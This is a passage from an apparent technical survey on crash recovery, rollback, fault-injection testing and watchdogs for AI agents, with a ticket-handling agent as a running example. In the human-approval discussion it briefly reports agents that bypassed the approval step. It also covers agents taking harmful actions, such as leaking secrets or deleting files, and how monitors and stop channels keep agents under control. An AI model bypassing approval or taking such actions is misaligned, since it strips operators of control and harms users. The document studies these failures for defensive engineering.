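A runtime can avoid some compensations by delaying actions until the whole task is ready. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat a group of tool calls as a transaction, which either commits (becomes final) or aborts. What happens in the meantime depends on the kind of action:

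| Kind of action | Example | Before the commit | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Waits in the runtime | The runtime discards it |
| Reversible | Hotel booking | Takes effect at once | The runtime compensates for it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | Waits in the runtime | The runtime never sends it |

Atomix also waits for earlier work on the same records to finish, so that two agents can't act on outdated information about one order.

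In a test with 30 customer service tasks per method, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue, while most of the alternatives reached between 0% and 7%. The other alternative, a simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the steps, reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix.

The two methods differed more clearly in a test with emails. The researchers made 500 transactions fail and counted how many invalid emails went out:

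| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

All methods also sent all 500 valid emails in a separate check. Two other methods that hold emails back had no leaks either, so the delay prevents the leaks, and Atomix's main advantage over them was needing less code for each tool. The last row shows that the protection depends on a correct label. The count leaves out emails that the provider had sent before the runtime recorded the call, a gap that a crash exposes.

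When an action is held back, the agent receives only a note that it is queued, so any next step that needs the real result, such as a payment reference, has to wait. And if a transaction releases two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime can prevent this unless the outside services support a joint commit. They don't claim that their single-process prototype provides exactly-once actions after a crash.

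*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) uses a similar queue, called an effect outbox, for messages and other external actions, and keeps file changes in a separate copy until the commit. After a crash, unreleased actions stay in the queue. Cordon resends a released action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, the action goes to review or compensation.

Cordon stopped all 45 test tasks that contained a harmful action, such as sending a secret in a message or deleting many files. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built both the tasks and the imitations, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop harmful actions they didn't think of. When Cordon asked for approval and the test always granted it, tasks took about 23% longer.

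In 15 further trials, an agent made a bad change to its files and Cordon reversed it, typically in about 4 milliseconds. The agent could continue in all 15. After Git's ordinary restore command, the agent could not continue in any trial, because newly created files remained. A more thorough Git reset worked in 12 trials but didn't restore file permissions. These trials covered only local files, which are the easiest part to reverse.

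### Actions with no inverse

Nothing can undo an email once a customer has read it. A second message can correct the first, but by then the customer may have told a relative, spent the expected refund or posted a complaint.

A compensation system has to identify actions that can't be undone. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of printing, where raising an error because nobody can "unprint" a page would get in the way of normal work. But the same rule treats a sent email like a lookup, so a rollback can finish without reporting that the email was sent. Labels like those in Atomix are safer because a developer has to state whether a tool changes nothing, makes changes that can be reversed, or makes changes that can't.

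The order of the steps also helps. The ticket agent should send "Your refund is on its way" only after the bank has confirmed the payment, so that the customer is never told about a refund that failed. The email can still go out twice if the runtime crashes after sending it but before recording that it did. If the email provider doesn't support idempotency keys or let the agent look up sent messages, the agent has to risk either sending the email twice or not sending it at all.

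The choice depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the action took effect, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of a missing action. Retrying has an expected cost of pD, and not retrying has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, so retrying is better if

p < M / (M + D)

For the email, a duplicate might cost $1 in annoyance and a missing email $10 in complaints, so the agent should resend unless it is more than 91% likely that the first one went out. For the refund, a duplicate costs $80 and a missing payment perhaps $10, since the customer will write again. The agent should retry only if the chance that the bank has already paid is below 11%. People can rarely estimate these chances that precisely after a lost reply, so the agent should resend the email and leave the refund to a person.

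## How is recovery tested by fault injection?

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see whether a system detects them and recovers. Engineers need it because recovery code rarely runs in normal operation. The ticket agent could pay a thousand refunds without crashing between a payment and its log entry, and those refunds would be no evidence that it handles such a crash correctly.

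### The parts of a test

Suppose the operator wants to know whether a crash can make the ticket agent pay a refund twice. A useful test has six parts:

- The *fault model* lists the kinds of fault that the test covers. Here it contains only the sudden death of the runtime, so the test can't reveal anything about a damaged disk.
- The *injection point* is the place and moment at which the fault strikes, in this case after the bank has paid and before the runtime has saved the reply.
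- The *workload* is what the agent is doing at the time, for instance working through thirty different tickets with approved refunds.
- The *proof of the fault* is a record, separate from the agent's own log, that the fault happened as planned.
- The *oracle* is an independent record of the true outcome, such as a test bank's list of payments.
- The *pass condition* defines success. It could be one payment per ticket, with the ticket closed within 30 minutes and no help from a person.

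The tester should write down the pass condition before the first run, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that a late or half-finished recovery was good enough. Jarmak recommends this practice for agents that write software, and Mastouri and colleagues settled their predictions before running their container tests.

A tester who kills the runtime at random will rarely hit the gap between the payment and the saved reply. If the gap lasts 0.2 seconds and a ticket takes five minutes, a random kill hits it about once in 1,500 tries. The tester would need about 4,500 kills for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. An easier method is to have the test bank pay the refund and then hold back its reply until the tester has killed the runtime.

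Testers need proof that each fault occurred, because an injection can fail unnoticed. If the script kills the wrong process, or the agent finishes before the fault strikes, the run looks like a perfect recovery. Xu had to exclude the lost and delayed replies from the first set of trials because there was no such proof for them. The injector in Zhang and colleagues' telemetry study writes the type and location of every fault to a separate record.

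The injector can also cause unintended failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector that sits between an agent and its tools. It reads each call, determines whether to inject a fault, changes the reply if necessary and records what it did. Its random choices are generated from a fixed starting number, so other testers can repeat the same schedule of faults. It also has a null mode, which passes every reply through unchanged. If the agent does worse in null mode than without the injector, the injector itself is causing some of the failures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that keeps matching traces of runs with and without faults, so testers can more easily find where they diverge.

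### From chip pins to agents

In 1990, Arlat and colleagues published a general method for testing fault-tolerant computers. They described an experiment much as the list above does, by its faults, the activity that exercises them, the readings the tester takes and the measures calculated from those readings. Their equipment forced wrong signals onto the pins of chips, and they used it on systems including a computer for railway signals.

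Faults in large programs are harder to cover because they can combine. FATE, a 2011 tool for testing online storage systems, made reads, writes and network calls fail, alone and in combination. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that FATE was meant to explore the combinations of faults an application may face. Its companion, DESTINI, served as the oracle by checking each run against rules that engineers wrote for correct recovery.

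There are soon too many combinations of faults to try them all. Lineage-driven fault injection, which followed in 2015, starts from a successful run and works backwards to find what the result depended on. Suppose a refund succeeds because the runtime sends the request and resends it if no reply comes. Losing only the first request shows little, because the retry can still complete the refund. The method would select a combination of faults that stops both attempts, such as a lost request followed by a crash before the retry.

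Chaos engineering moved the tests into live systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down random servers while customers are using the service, and engineers check whether a measure of normal operation, such as the number of videos started per second, stays steady. This reveals dependencies that a test system may lack. Live testing suits a video service because a viewer whose film stops can press play again. A duplicate refund costs money, so the ticket agent's first tests should run on a copy of its system with a test bank and a test email server.

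*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) extended the approach to agents with a tool that injects faults between an agent and the programs it calls. Iannillo built the tool because most robustness tests for agents dealt with hostile instructions and overlooked ordinary faults, such as a program that crashes or times out.

### A test plan for the ticket agent

Suppose the ticket agent sends a heartbeat after each finished step. The watchdog checks every 3 minutes and fires after 15 minutes of silence. The runtime cancels any model call after 5 minutes, and the supervisor gives up after three failed restarts. Refunds pass through a gateway that needs a recent signal from the watchdog. The operator could then inject nine faults:

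| Fault | Evidence that it happened | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the runtime, then wake it after the restart | The operating system lists the process as stopped | The watchdog fires within 18 minutes. The new copy finishes the ticket, and the gateway rejects requests from the old copy |
| Kill the runtime in the middle of a refund | The test bank shows the payment, but the runtime's log doesn't | The new copy asks the bank, finds the payment and closes the ticket. The customer gets one refund |
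| Delay one model reply by 4 minutes and another by 20 | The injector's log shows both delays | The agent waits for the first reply. It cancels the second call after 5 minutes and tries again. The watchdog doesn't fire |
| Force a loop by making the order lookup return the same error each time | The lookup tool's log shows identical calls | The repetition check flags the loop and the runtime warns the agent. If the loop continues, the supervisor pauses the agent and alerts someone |
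| Fill the disk that holds the log | A test write fails | The runtime can't record its intent to pay, so it sends no refund. Staff get an alert |
| Cut the network for 30 minutes | Test messages fail in both directions | The old copy's lease expires. When the connection returns, only one copy can act, and no refund goes out twice |
| Set the clock an hour forward, then an hour back | The machine shows the wrong time | The watchdog doesn't fire, and no lease ends early or late |
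| Kill the watchdog | The process is gone | An outside alarm goes off, and the gateway holds refunds after ten minutes. The agent keeps drafting replies |
| Kill each new copy during its recovery, three times in a row | The supervisor's log shows three failed starts | The bank still shows one payment. The supervisor stops restarting the agent and alerts someone |

In two of these tests, the watchdog should do nothing. Without them, a watchdog that restarted the agent at the slightest delay would pass every test.

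The freeze test has to include waking the old copy after the restart, to check whether it and its replacement can both act on the same ticket. Killing the old copy would also trigger a restart, but it wouldn't test this.

One kill isn't enough to test the refund, because the correct response depends on how far the refund had got. Jarmak uses five kill points, from work that hasn't started to work whose result is safely stored. For a refund, these could be:

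1. before the runtime records its intent to pay
2. after the record, but before it sends the request
3. after it sends the request, but before the bank pays
4. after the bank pays, but before the runtime saves the reply
5. after it saves the reply

The bank should end up with exactly one payment in all five cases. A runtime that always retries without an idempotency key would pass when killed at either of the first two points and fail when killed at the fourth. A kill at the third point tests whether the runtime can handle a late payment.

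Networks can also fail without being cut completely. NetEm, a network emulator, can lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic. A duplicated refund request is a good test of whether the bank recognises a repeated key.

The clock test changes the system clock to check how the watchdog measures the time since the last heartbeat. If the watchdog uses the time of day, setting the clock forward an hour makes a fresh heartbeat look an hour old and causes a false alarm. Setting it back an hour can hide a real stall for an extra hour. Timeouts should use the computer's other kind of clock, which only counts elapsed time and ignores such changes.

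Nine faults give 81 ordered pairs, if the same fault may occur twice. At 20 minutes per test, running every pair once would take 27 hours, and running every sequence of three would take about ten days. The operator can instead select pairs in which one fault disables the safeguard against the other. For example, the operator could kill the watchdog and then freeze the agent, or kill the runtime in the middle of a refund and then cut the connection to the bank before the new copy can check whether the payment went through.

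### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that the system detects a fault and handles it correctly once it occurs. For faults that call for a restart, it is the product of three probabilities:

C = P(detection) × P(restart, if detected) × P(correct continuation, if restarted)

If the watchdog detects 95% of faults, 98% of the restarts it triggers work, and 90% of the restarted copies continue correctly, coverage is

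0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84

Out of 1,000 faults, the watchdog misses 50, another 19 end without a working restart, and in 93 the agent restarts but continues incorrectly. The remaining 838 end in a correct recovery. A display that counts only successful restarts would show 931 recoveries, because it would include the 93 cases in which the agent continues incorrectly.

The breakdown also helps the operator decide what to improve. Perfect detection would raise coverage to 88%, while perfect continuation would raise it to 93%. The 93 wrong continuations may do the most harm, because the agent appears to be working again. Diagnostic coverage in the industrial safety standards measures only detection, so it can't reveal them.

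For a loop or a full disk, the middle factor should be the response the test plan specifies, such as a pause, rather than a restart.

Coverage also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose the ticket agent recovers correctly from 95% of stalls but only 50% of mid-action crashes. A test with equal numbers of both gives a coverage of 72.5%. If 98% of real faults are stalls, coverage in operation is about 94%. It is best to report coverage separately for each kind of fault, since the average can be high even when recovery from a rare but serious fault is poor.

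### How many trials are enough

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each recovery fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a tester would get 300 clean trials at most about 5% of the time.

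If the ticket agent fails every 20 hours, it needs about 36 recoveries a month. If 1% of those recoveries fail, there will be a failed recovery about every three months.

The calculation requires independent trials. Suppose the tester has 28 different tickets and runs each about eleven times. If the result depends mainly on the ticket, the repeats add little information, and the tester has closer to 28 independent cases than 300. With 28 cases and no failures, the limit is about 10%, which would allow three or four bad recoveries a month. By the same reasoning, the 42 distinct actions in Xu's experiment give a limit of about 7%.

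Repeats are still useful with agents, because a model may respond differently to the same fault on the next run. A good test includes both repeats, to measure this variation, and new tickets, to measure how much the result depends on the task.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) ran 1,280 test episodes and estimates that measuring rare failures precisely may take more than 10,000. If 10,000 independent trials produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.03%.

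These limits apply only to the kinds of fault tested. A million successful recoveries from crashes provide no estimate of how the system will handle an expired password if nobody has tested that. Operators can cover more kinds of fault by adding every real incident to the test plan, but the plan will always miss some future faults.

### When the injector does the recovering

Most published tests of agents inject faults into tool replies or messages from other agents while the runtime keeps working. They measure how well an agent continues after a fault and don't involve a watchdog or a restart.

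Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. One of their twelve measures is fault robustness, which they calculate as

R = accuracy with injected faults / accuracy without faults

with a maximum of 1. Most models scored close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that models handle technical failures gracefully, although rephrasing an instruction still throws many of them off.

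Their injector gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. It selects 20% of calls for a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. But in the published pseudocode, the program around the call then retries on its own. The first attempt succeeds with a probability of 30%, the next with 50% and the last with 70%. The agent receives an error only if all three fail:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

Only 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent. The wrapper recovers from the other 89.5% of injected faults, and the agent gets a normal reply after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds.

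In a task with ten calls, the chance that the agent receives at least one fault is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%. Without the retries, it would be about 89%. Even an agent that failed every task in which it received a fault would keep about 81% of its normal accuracy on these tasks, so the measure shows little difference between agents that recover from faults and agents that never do.

The test is still informative about a complete system, since many operators put a similar wrapper around their tools. It shows that a few retries can hide most brief faults from an agent, but it is weak evidence that the models themselves recover well. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that the faults they tested cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

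The mix of faults also makes the test easier, because 90% of the injected faults are explicit errors. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty replies, which an agent might accept as genuine.

### Errors that agents can see

Gupta's benchmark passes the errors it injects to the agent without retrying. It has 20 tasks from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. With faults in about one call in six, ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%).

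Gupta concludes that the simpler design copes better with faults, but the sample is too small to establish this. If both designs were equally good and the faults were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. The finding that rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) do the most harm is even weaker. Agents completed 75 of 80 episodes with only rate limits and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults.

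The benchmark's oracle checks the final state of the simulated system, which is better than asking the agent whether it succeeded. In a flight task, it checks that the right passenger has a confirmed booking on the right flight. As published, this check wouldn't detect an extra booking on another flight, so an oracle for the ticket agent also has to check for unwanted effects.

Neither Gupta's injector nor the one used by Rabanser and colleagues simulates a timeout after the tool has acted. In both sets of pseudocode, a call that ends in a timeout error never reaches the tool, so a retry is always safe, and an agent that blindly retries every refund would do well in both tests. An injector can cover the missing case by carrying out the action and then discarding the reply.

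### Errors that look like answers

A tool can also return a plausible but wrong answer, such as an outdated stock count. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such silent faults with visible ones. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 basic tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 cases.

ToolMaze plans its faults in advance, and every model gets the same false reply at the same point in a task. If several tools could do the same job, the fault applies to whichever one the agent chooses first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent actually met the fault:

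recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery / runs in which the fault occurred

An agent can recover by retrying, by switching to another tool or, if the task has become impossible, by stopping. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when their instructions included a warning that tools might fail. The figures for silent faults are derived from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

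| Duration | Visible error | Plausible but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Retrying is enough after a temporary error, but a permanent one requires a new plan. With a silent fault, the agent first has to notice that something is wrong. The warning in the instructions helped some models a lot. Under temporary silent faults, it raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 7% to 43%. Without faults, the model completed 69% to 71%. An operator can add such a warning with almost no effort.

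Larger models didn't recover much better. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size went with about 18 percentage points more success on tasks without faults, but only 5 points more recovery. Six models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and newer models may do better.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar difference with another set of faults. It tested five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault, with ten cases of each. On average, the configurations passed 92% of the cases with faults in running a tool and 47.5% of those with faulty data. Truncated and empty model replies are also silent faults. According to the project page of *agentchaos sdk*, an injection tool with 65 fault settings, they spread through a system without an error message and can do more harm than more severe faults.

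Ordinary code can detect some silent faults for the agent. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested such monitors on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults, and ran each task with and without the monitor in random order. When a result violates a condition, the monitor adds a note to the tool's reply that names the condition and lists tools that could help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that the monitor raised the success rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most tasks still failed, so such a monitor can't replace a check of the final result.

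### Did the agent have a chance to notice?

When an agent acts on false information, a tester may wrongly conclude that it ignored evidence it never received. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the agent ignored evidence from cases where it received none, using 1,191 runs with injected faults in simulated shops and airlines.

In one injected fault, the agent tries to change a flight booking and the tool reports success, but the booking stays the same. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again. One agent might do so before telling the customer that the flight has changed, another only afterwards, and a third never. All three may make the same false statement, but only the first would already have seen evidence against it.

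He and colleagues first checked that the agent could obtain contradicting evidence in time with its normal tools, then recorded when that evidence arrived. It arrived in 44 of the runs in which the agent relied on the false information. In 17 of these, it came before the agent first used the affected fact, and in the other 27 it came too late.

The remedy depends on whether the agent had the evidence before it acted. If it did, it needs better judgement, or a program that compares the two facts. If the evidence came too late, the runtime can require the agent to reread a record after every change. For the ticket agent, the pass condition could require it to read the customer's record after an address change and before it confirms the change by email.

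### Faults between agents

When agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes another's input. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems of cooperating agents by changing instructions, rewriting replies from models and tools, or interfering with the delivery of messages.

In one example, a user asks for a silk scarf, but the injector changes the agent's order to wool socks. The shop replies that it can't find wool socks. The agent then orders a wool scarf and reports that it has ordered a scarf. A test that only checks whether the agent got past the error would count this as a recovery. A better response is to return to the user's request for a silk scarf.

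In another example, an agent receives three copies of a message telling it to open the next page of a website. If it obeys all three, it ends up on page 7 instead of page 5. If each message has a number, the receiver can discard the extra copies, just as a bank recognises a repeated idempotency key. This safeguard is in the software around the model, while the scarf example depends on the agents' reasoning. Jia and colleagues sort the ways systems cope with faults into four tiers: mechanism, rule, prompt and reasoning.

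The structure of the system affected the results about as much as the model did. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next and never gets it back, so an early fault can ruin everything that follows. Designs in which agents return work for correction neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear systems collapse. More advanced models reasoned better about meaning but were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions, because they followed instructions more strictly.

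## Does recovery work when people rely on it?

Public reports describe many recoveries after which the user still had to repair something. These reports can't show how often recovery fails, because people seldom report the times it works.

The broadest evidence comes from Hapuarachchi's *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, which grades the public record on 50 systems up to 9 November 2026. Twelve are runtimes that keep agents working over long periods, such as OpenHands and n8n, and 26 are coding harnesses, such as GitHub Copilot's coding agent. The other 12 are research runtimes, such as Atomix and RAC, whose builders propose a recovery method and usually test it on a benchmark.

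### How the study graded the evidence

For each system, the study looked for eight mechanisms: checkpoint and resume, retries and timeouts, rollback of the agent's own state, compensation, validation gates (checks that work must pass before it goes further), human approval or interruption, sandboxes, and trace logs that help with recovery. It gave each mechanism the highest level for which it found evidence:

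- *L0:* no evidence found
- *L1:* the documentation describes the mechanism
- *L2:* an example, test or tutorial demonstrates it
- *L3:* a paper or benchmark measures it
- *L4:* an identifiable person reports using it in a real run

The levels rank how close the evidence is to real use, not how well the mechanism works. A rollback that destroyed somebody's files would still reach L4. The study therefore recorded separately whether each L4 run recovered fully, partially or not at all.

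AI agents graded the systems in two passes, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, with the same fixed rules and no access to each other's results. The two passes agreed on the level for 298 of the 400 combinations of system and mechanism (74.5%). A further AI pass, blinded to which model had given which answer, settled the disagreements using the rules. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against its source, but no second person graded the systems independently.

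In 35 cases, both passes recorded that somebody had used a mechanism in a real run, but they recorded different outcomes. The final dataset has only 128 cases of use in a real run, so the exact split between outcomes is less certain than the general pattern.

### What the reports describe

Of the 38 systems outside research, 36 had at least one mechanism with a report of real use. Of the 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery (15%), 54 a partial one (42%) and 45 a failure (35%). In the other ten, the outcome is unclear. Each combination of system and mechanism counts once, however many people used it or wrote about it.

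| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | 27 | 1 |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation gates together | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation | 0 | 0 |

Of the other 26 reports on checkpoint and resume, 13 describe partial recoveries and 13 describe failures. Some users could resume a session only after deleting a stale lock by hand. A lock marks a session as in use, and a crash can leave it behind. Other sessions came back without their settings.

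Candea and colleagues found earlier that unexpected reboots most often lose data when a program doesn't cleanly separate recovering its data from recovering its process. This helps explain faults such as stale locks, which are saved data about processes that no longer exist.

If a person at the keyboard can delete a lock in a minute, the recovery counts as partial. But if the watchdog restarts the ticket agent at 3:10 a.m. and the new copy finds the same lock, nobody is there to delete it. Several of the partial recoveries would probably have been failures in an unattended system.

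None of the 25 reports on trace logs describes an outright failure. In the successful cases, the log let somebody find the fault and repair the run. But a log doesn't restore anything, so it has fewer ways to fail, and a user who found the log useless would probably complain about the crash instead. These reports support keeping logs, but not using them in place of a working checkpoint.

Human approval led to full recovery in seven cases and failed in nine. Some users interrupted a runaway loop in time. In other cases, the agent bypassed the approval step, or a person had approved the damaging action in advance, as the Gemini CLI user did by clicking "allow always".

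### Why these aren't failure rates

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from a user is an issue on GitHub, the site where most of these projects keep their code. People file issues when something breaks and have no reason to write one when their session resumes normally.

The size of this effect is unknown, and the answer depends on it almost completely. Let k be how many times more likely people are to report an incomplete recovery than a full one. The real odds of an incomplete recovery are then

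real odds = reported odds / k

For checkpoint and resume, the reported odds are 26 to 1. If the 27 reports were a random sample of everything users reported, the real share of incomplete recoveries would be:

| k | Incomplete recoveries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

A value of 1,000 isn't absurd for a feature that people use every day without thinking about it. The same 27 reports could come from a mechanism that nearly always fails or from one that nearly always works. Hapuarachchi makes the same point without the calculation and warns against reading the outcomes as a failure rate.

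Comparing mechanisms is a little safer, since a bias that affected them all equally wouldn't change their order. If resuming and trace logs were equally likely to end in a full recovery, resuming would fall this far behind by chance about one time in fifty. But the bias probably affects some mechanisms more than others, for the reason given above about logs.

### Undo that loses work

Two of the study's cases show how a user can lose work even when the recovery command runs. The first involves Aider, a coding agent that works in a terminal. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the agent saves each edit as a separate commit, a recorded version of the project. If a file already contains uncommitted changes by the user, Aider first commits those separately. The `/undo` command can then remove the agent's last edit.

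One user ran Aider's `/undo` on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Aider's release notes suggest this was a bug, although Hapuarachchi presents it as the mechanism doing exactly what it was built for. Version 0.27.0 includes a fix that limits `/undo` to the files in the last commit, so that it no longer overwrites uncommitted changes in other files. The notes don't identify the user's report, but they describe the same kind of loss.

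A simple test could easily have missed this. If the tester starts with a clean folder, lets the agent make one edit and undoes it, the result is correct. The loss occurs only if the folder also contains unrelated, unfinished work, as a real project usually does.

In the second case, a user of the coding agent Kilo Code chose "revert" after the agent had divided a job among sub-agents, helpers it starts for parts of the work. The command undid the main agent's edits but not the sub-agents'. If the main agent had renamed a function and a sub-agent had updated the code that calls it, the project would no longer run after such a revert.

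Other products have similar documented limits. According to Anthropic, rewinding a session in its coding agent Claude Code usually doesn't restore files that a sub-agent edited, and it never restores files or folders that a shell command changed or deleted. Anthropic recommends using Git as well. Kiro, another coding agent, has the opposite problem. According to its documentation, returning to a checkpoint discards any changes the user has made by hand since then.

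These losses follow from each command's recovery boundary, which may not match what a user expects from "undo".

### When the recovery code is the fault

Recovery code can also contain bugs. In *Undo deletes file created by Agent after multiple edits*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply confirms a known bug in which pressing undo on a file the agent had created deleted the whole file instead of reversing only the last change. The suggested workaround was to restore a checkpoint. Another thread, *Critical Data Loss Bug*, reports the fault on remote machines, where old state from the agent's session leaked into the undo command. The advice there was to commit often so that Git could recover whatever undo deleted.

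Engineers have much better evidence of this problem in server software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 randomly selected user-reported failures in five systems, including the Cassandra database and the HDFS file system. They called a failure catastrophic if most or all users lost service or data.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015), a shorter account of the work, reports that in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software made a nonfatal error fatal by handling it incorrectly. Many of the mistakes were trivial. Some error handlers, the code that runs when an operation reports an error, were empty, and others contained only a note such as "TODO" to finish them later. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, mentions one unfinished handler that took down a production cluster of 4,000 machines.

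The ticket agent's runtime could have the same flaw. Suppose the bank refuses a refund because the customer's card has expired, and the handler for that error is empty. The runtime carries on as if the bank had paid, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The 92% is the share of disasters that involved a bad error handler. It leaves out all the times a handler worked, so it doesn't measure how often handlers fail. But it does show where to look for bugs. The researchers wrote a program that searches source code for trivial mistakes in error handlers, and it found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers then confirmed or fixed.

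Yuan and colleagues also found that almost all the failures could be reproduced with three or fewer machines, although the services normally ran on many more. A failure usually required several events in a particular order. The logs typically contained enough information to diagnose and reproduce it. This is consistent with the agent reports, where trace logs had the better record. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures.

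Researchers have since studied crash recovery as a source of bugs. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024) cites a 2018 study by Gao and colleagues on crash recovery bugs in large distributed systems, and later studies of cloud service incidents.

Correct recovery code, like a watchdog, can still fail if it depends on the same things as the agent. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. A warning in the agent's instructions wouldn't have removed the agent's access. She also notes that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on a password that, if stolen, would let an attacker destroy the backups too. The ticket agent's account should therefore not have permission to delete the agent's checkpoints.

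### What researchers test and products lack

The study found no report of compensation in real use. Of the 38 systems outside research, only Langflow and Letta have anything similar. They undo their own internal writes if a later step fails, but they don't reverse anything the agent did in an outside service. No product in the sample offers a way to declare that "cancel booking" reverses "book flight".

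Research runtimes have the opposite profile. Six of the 12 describe compensation, and it has been measured on benchmarks in three. Rollback has been measured in six, and validation gates in six. The runtimes' papers state 56 recovery guarantees, 12 of them with a formal definition or proof, but the study found no evidence of any of them in real operation. For 11 of the 12 runtimes, it found no public sign that anyone operates them. The exception is AgentScope, a general framework whose vendor has publicly reported a deployment.

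Products mostly try to prevent harmful actions, through approval and sandboxes, or restore local files afterwards. This is partly because most of the 38 products are coding agents, whose work is largely files that version control can restore. A company that uses one of these products to issue refunds would have to build the steps for cancelling them itself. Some companies may have built such steps without publishing them, in which case the study would have missed them.

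Hapuarachchi is also a co-author of RAC, one of the research runtimes that offer compensation, and discloses this. This conflict of interest matters little for the main finding, because anyone could refute it by naming one product that offers compensation.

The research runtimes have no record of real use, and the projects behind the products seldom publish measurements of their own recovery.

### What would give a real rate

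To calculate a recovery rate, an operator has to count every attempt, including the ones that nobody noticed. The runtime and supervisor can do most of this automatically. For each attempt, the record would need:

- the fault and the software version, because these products change from week to week
- the outcome according to an outside record, such as the bank's list of payments
- any help from a person, and how long it took
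- a second look some days later, since a duplicate refund may surface only when a customer writes in

The operator should also inspect a random sample of runs with no recorded recovery, because a fault that the watchdog missed would not appear in the list of recoveries.

An operator needs roughly 1,800 independent recovery attempts to measure a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. At 36 recoveries a month, the ticket agent would take more than four years to produce that many. Fifty such agents would take about a month if their failures were independent.

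The companies and projects that distribute the software are best placed to collect this many cases. Since version 0.61.0, Aider has collected anonymous usage statistics from users who opt in, and it later asked up to 10% of its users to take part. Similar statistics could record each resume and undo, and whether the user repaired files by hand soon afterwards. People who agree to share data may differ from those who don't, but the resulting bias would probably be far smaller than in a list of complaints.

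In the meantime, an operator can turn public reports like those above into test cases, such as restarting an agent with a stale lock in place, undoing an edit while unrelated work is unsaved, and reverting a job that several sub-agents have shared.

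## Does a watchdog keep the agent under human oversight?

Under certain conditions, a watchdog can guarantee that a crashed or stalled agent stops or restarts within a set time, but it doesn't ensure that people can still see what the agent does, correct it or stop it after a restart. That depends on whether the operator stores people's decisions outside the agent and enforces them on every new copy.

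### The strongest guarantee

In its strongest defensible form, the guarantee is conditional:

*If a fault on the list occurs, and the watchdog and its stop channel work, the watchdog stops or restarts the agent within time T.*

The stop channel carries the watchdog's order to something that can end the agent's activity, such as the operating system. For the ticket agent, the list contains crashes and stalls, and T is the sum of the longest delays at each stage. The watchdog may wait 15 minutes for a heartbeat and another 3 for its next check. If it allows one minute for saving diagnostics, half a minute for a clean shutdown and half a minute for the kill, T is 20 minutes, measured from the last heartbeat.

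Each condition can fail. The list also leaves out wrong actions taken at normal speed. Adding them would make the guarantee only probabilistic, because detectors miss some misbehaviour. In a robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, unsafe activity continued in 22.2% of cases with their full monitoring system, compared with 100% without it.

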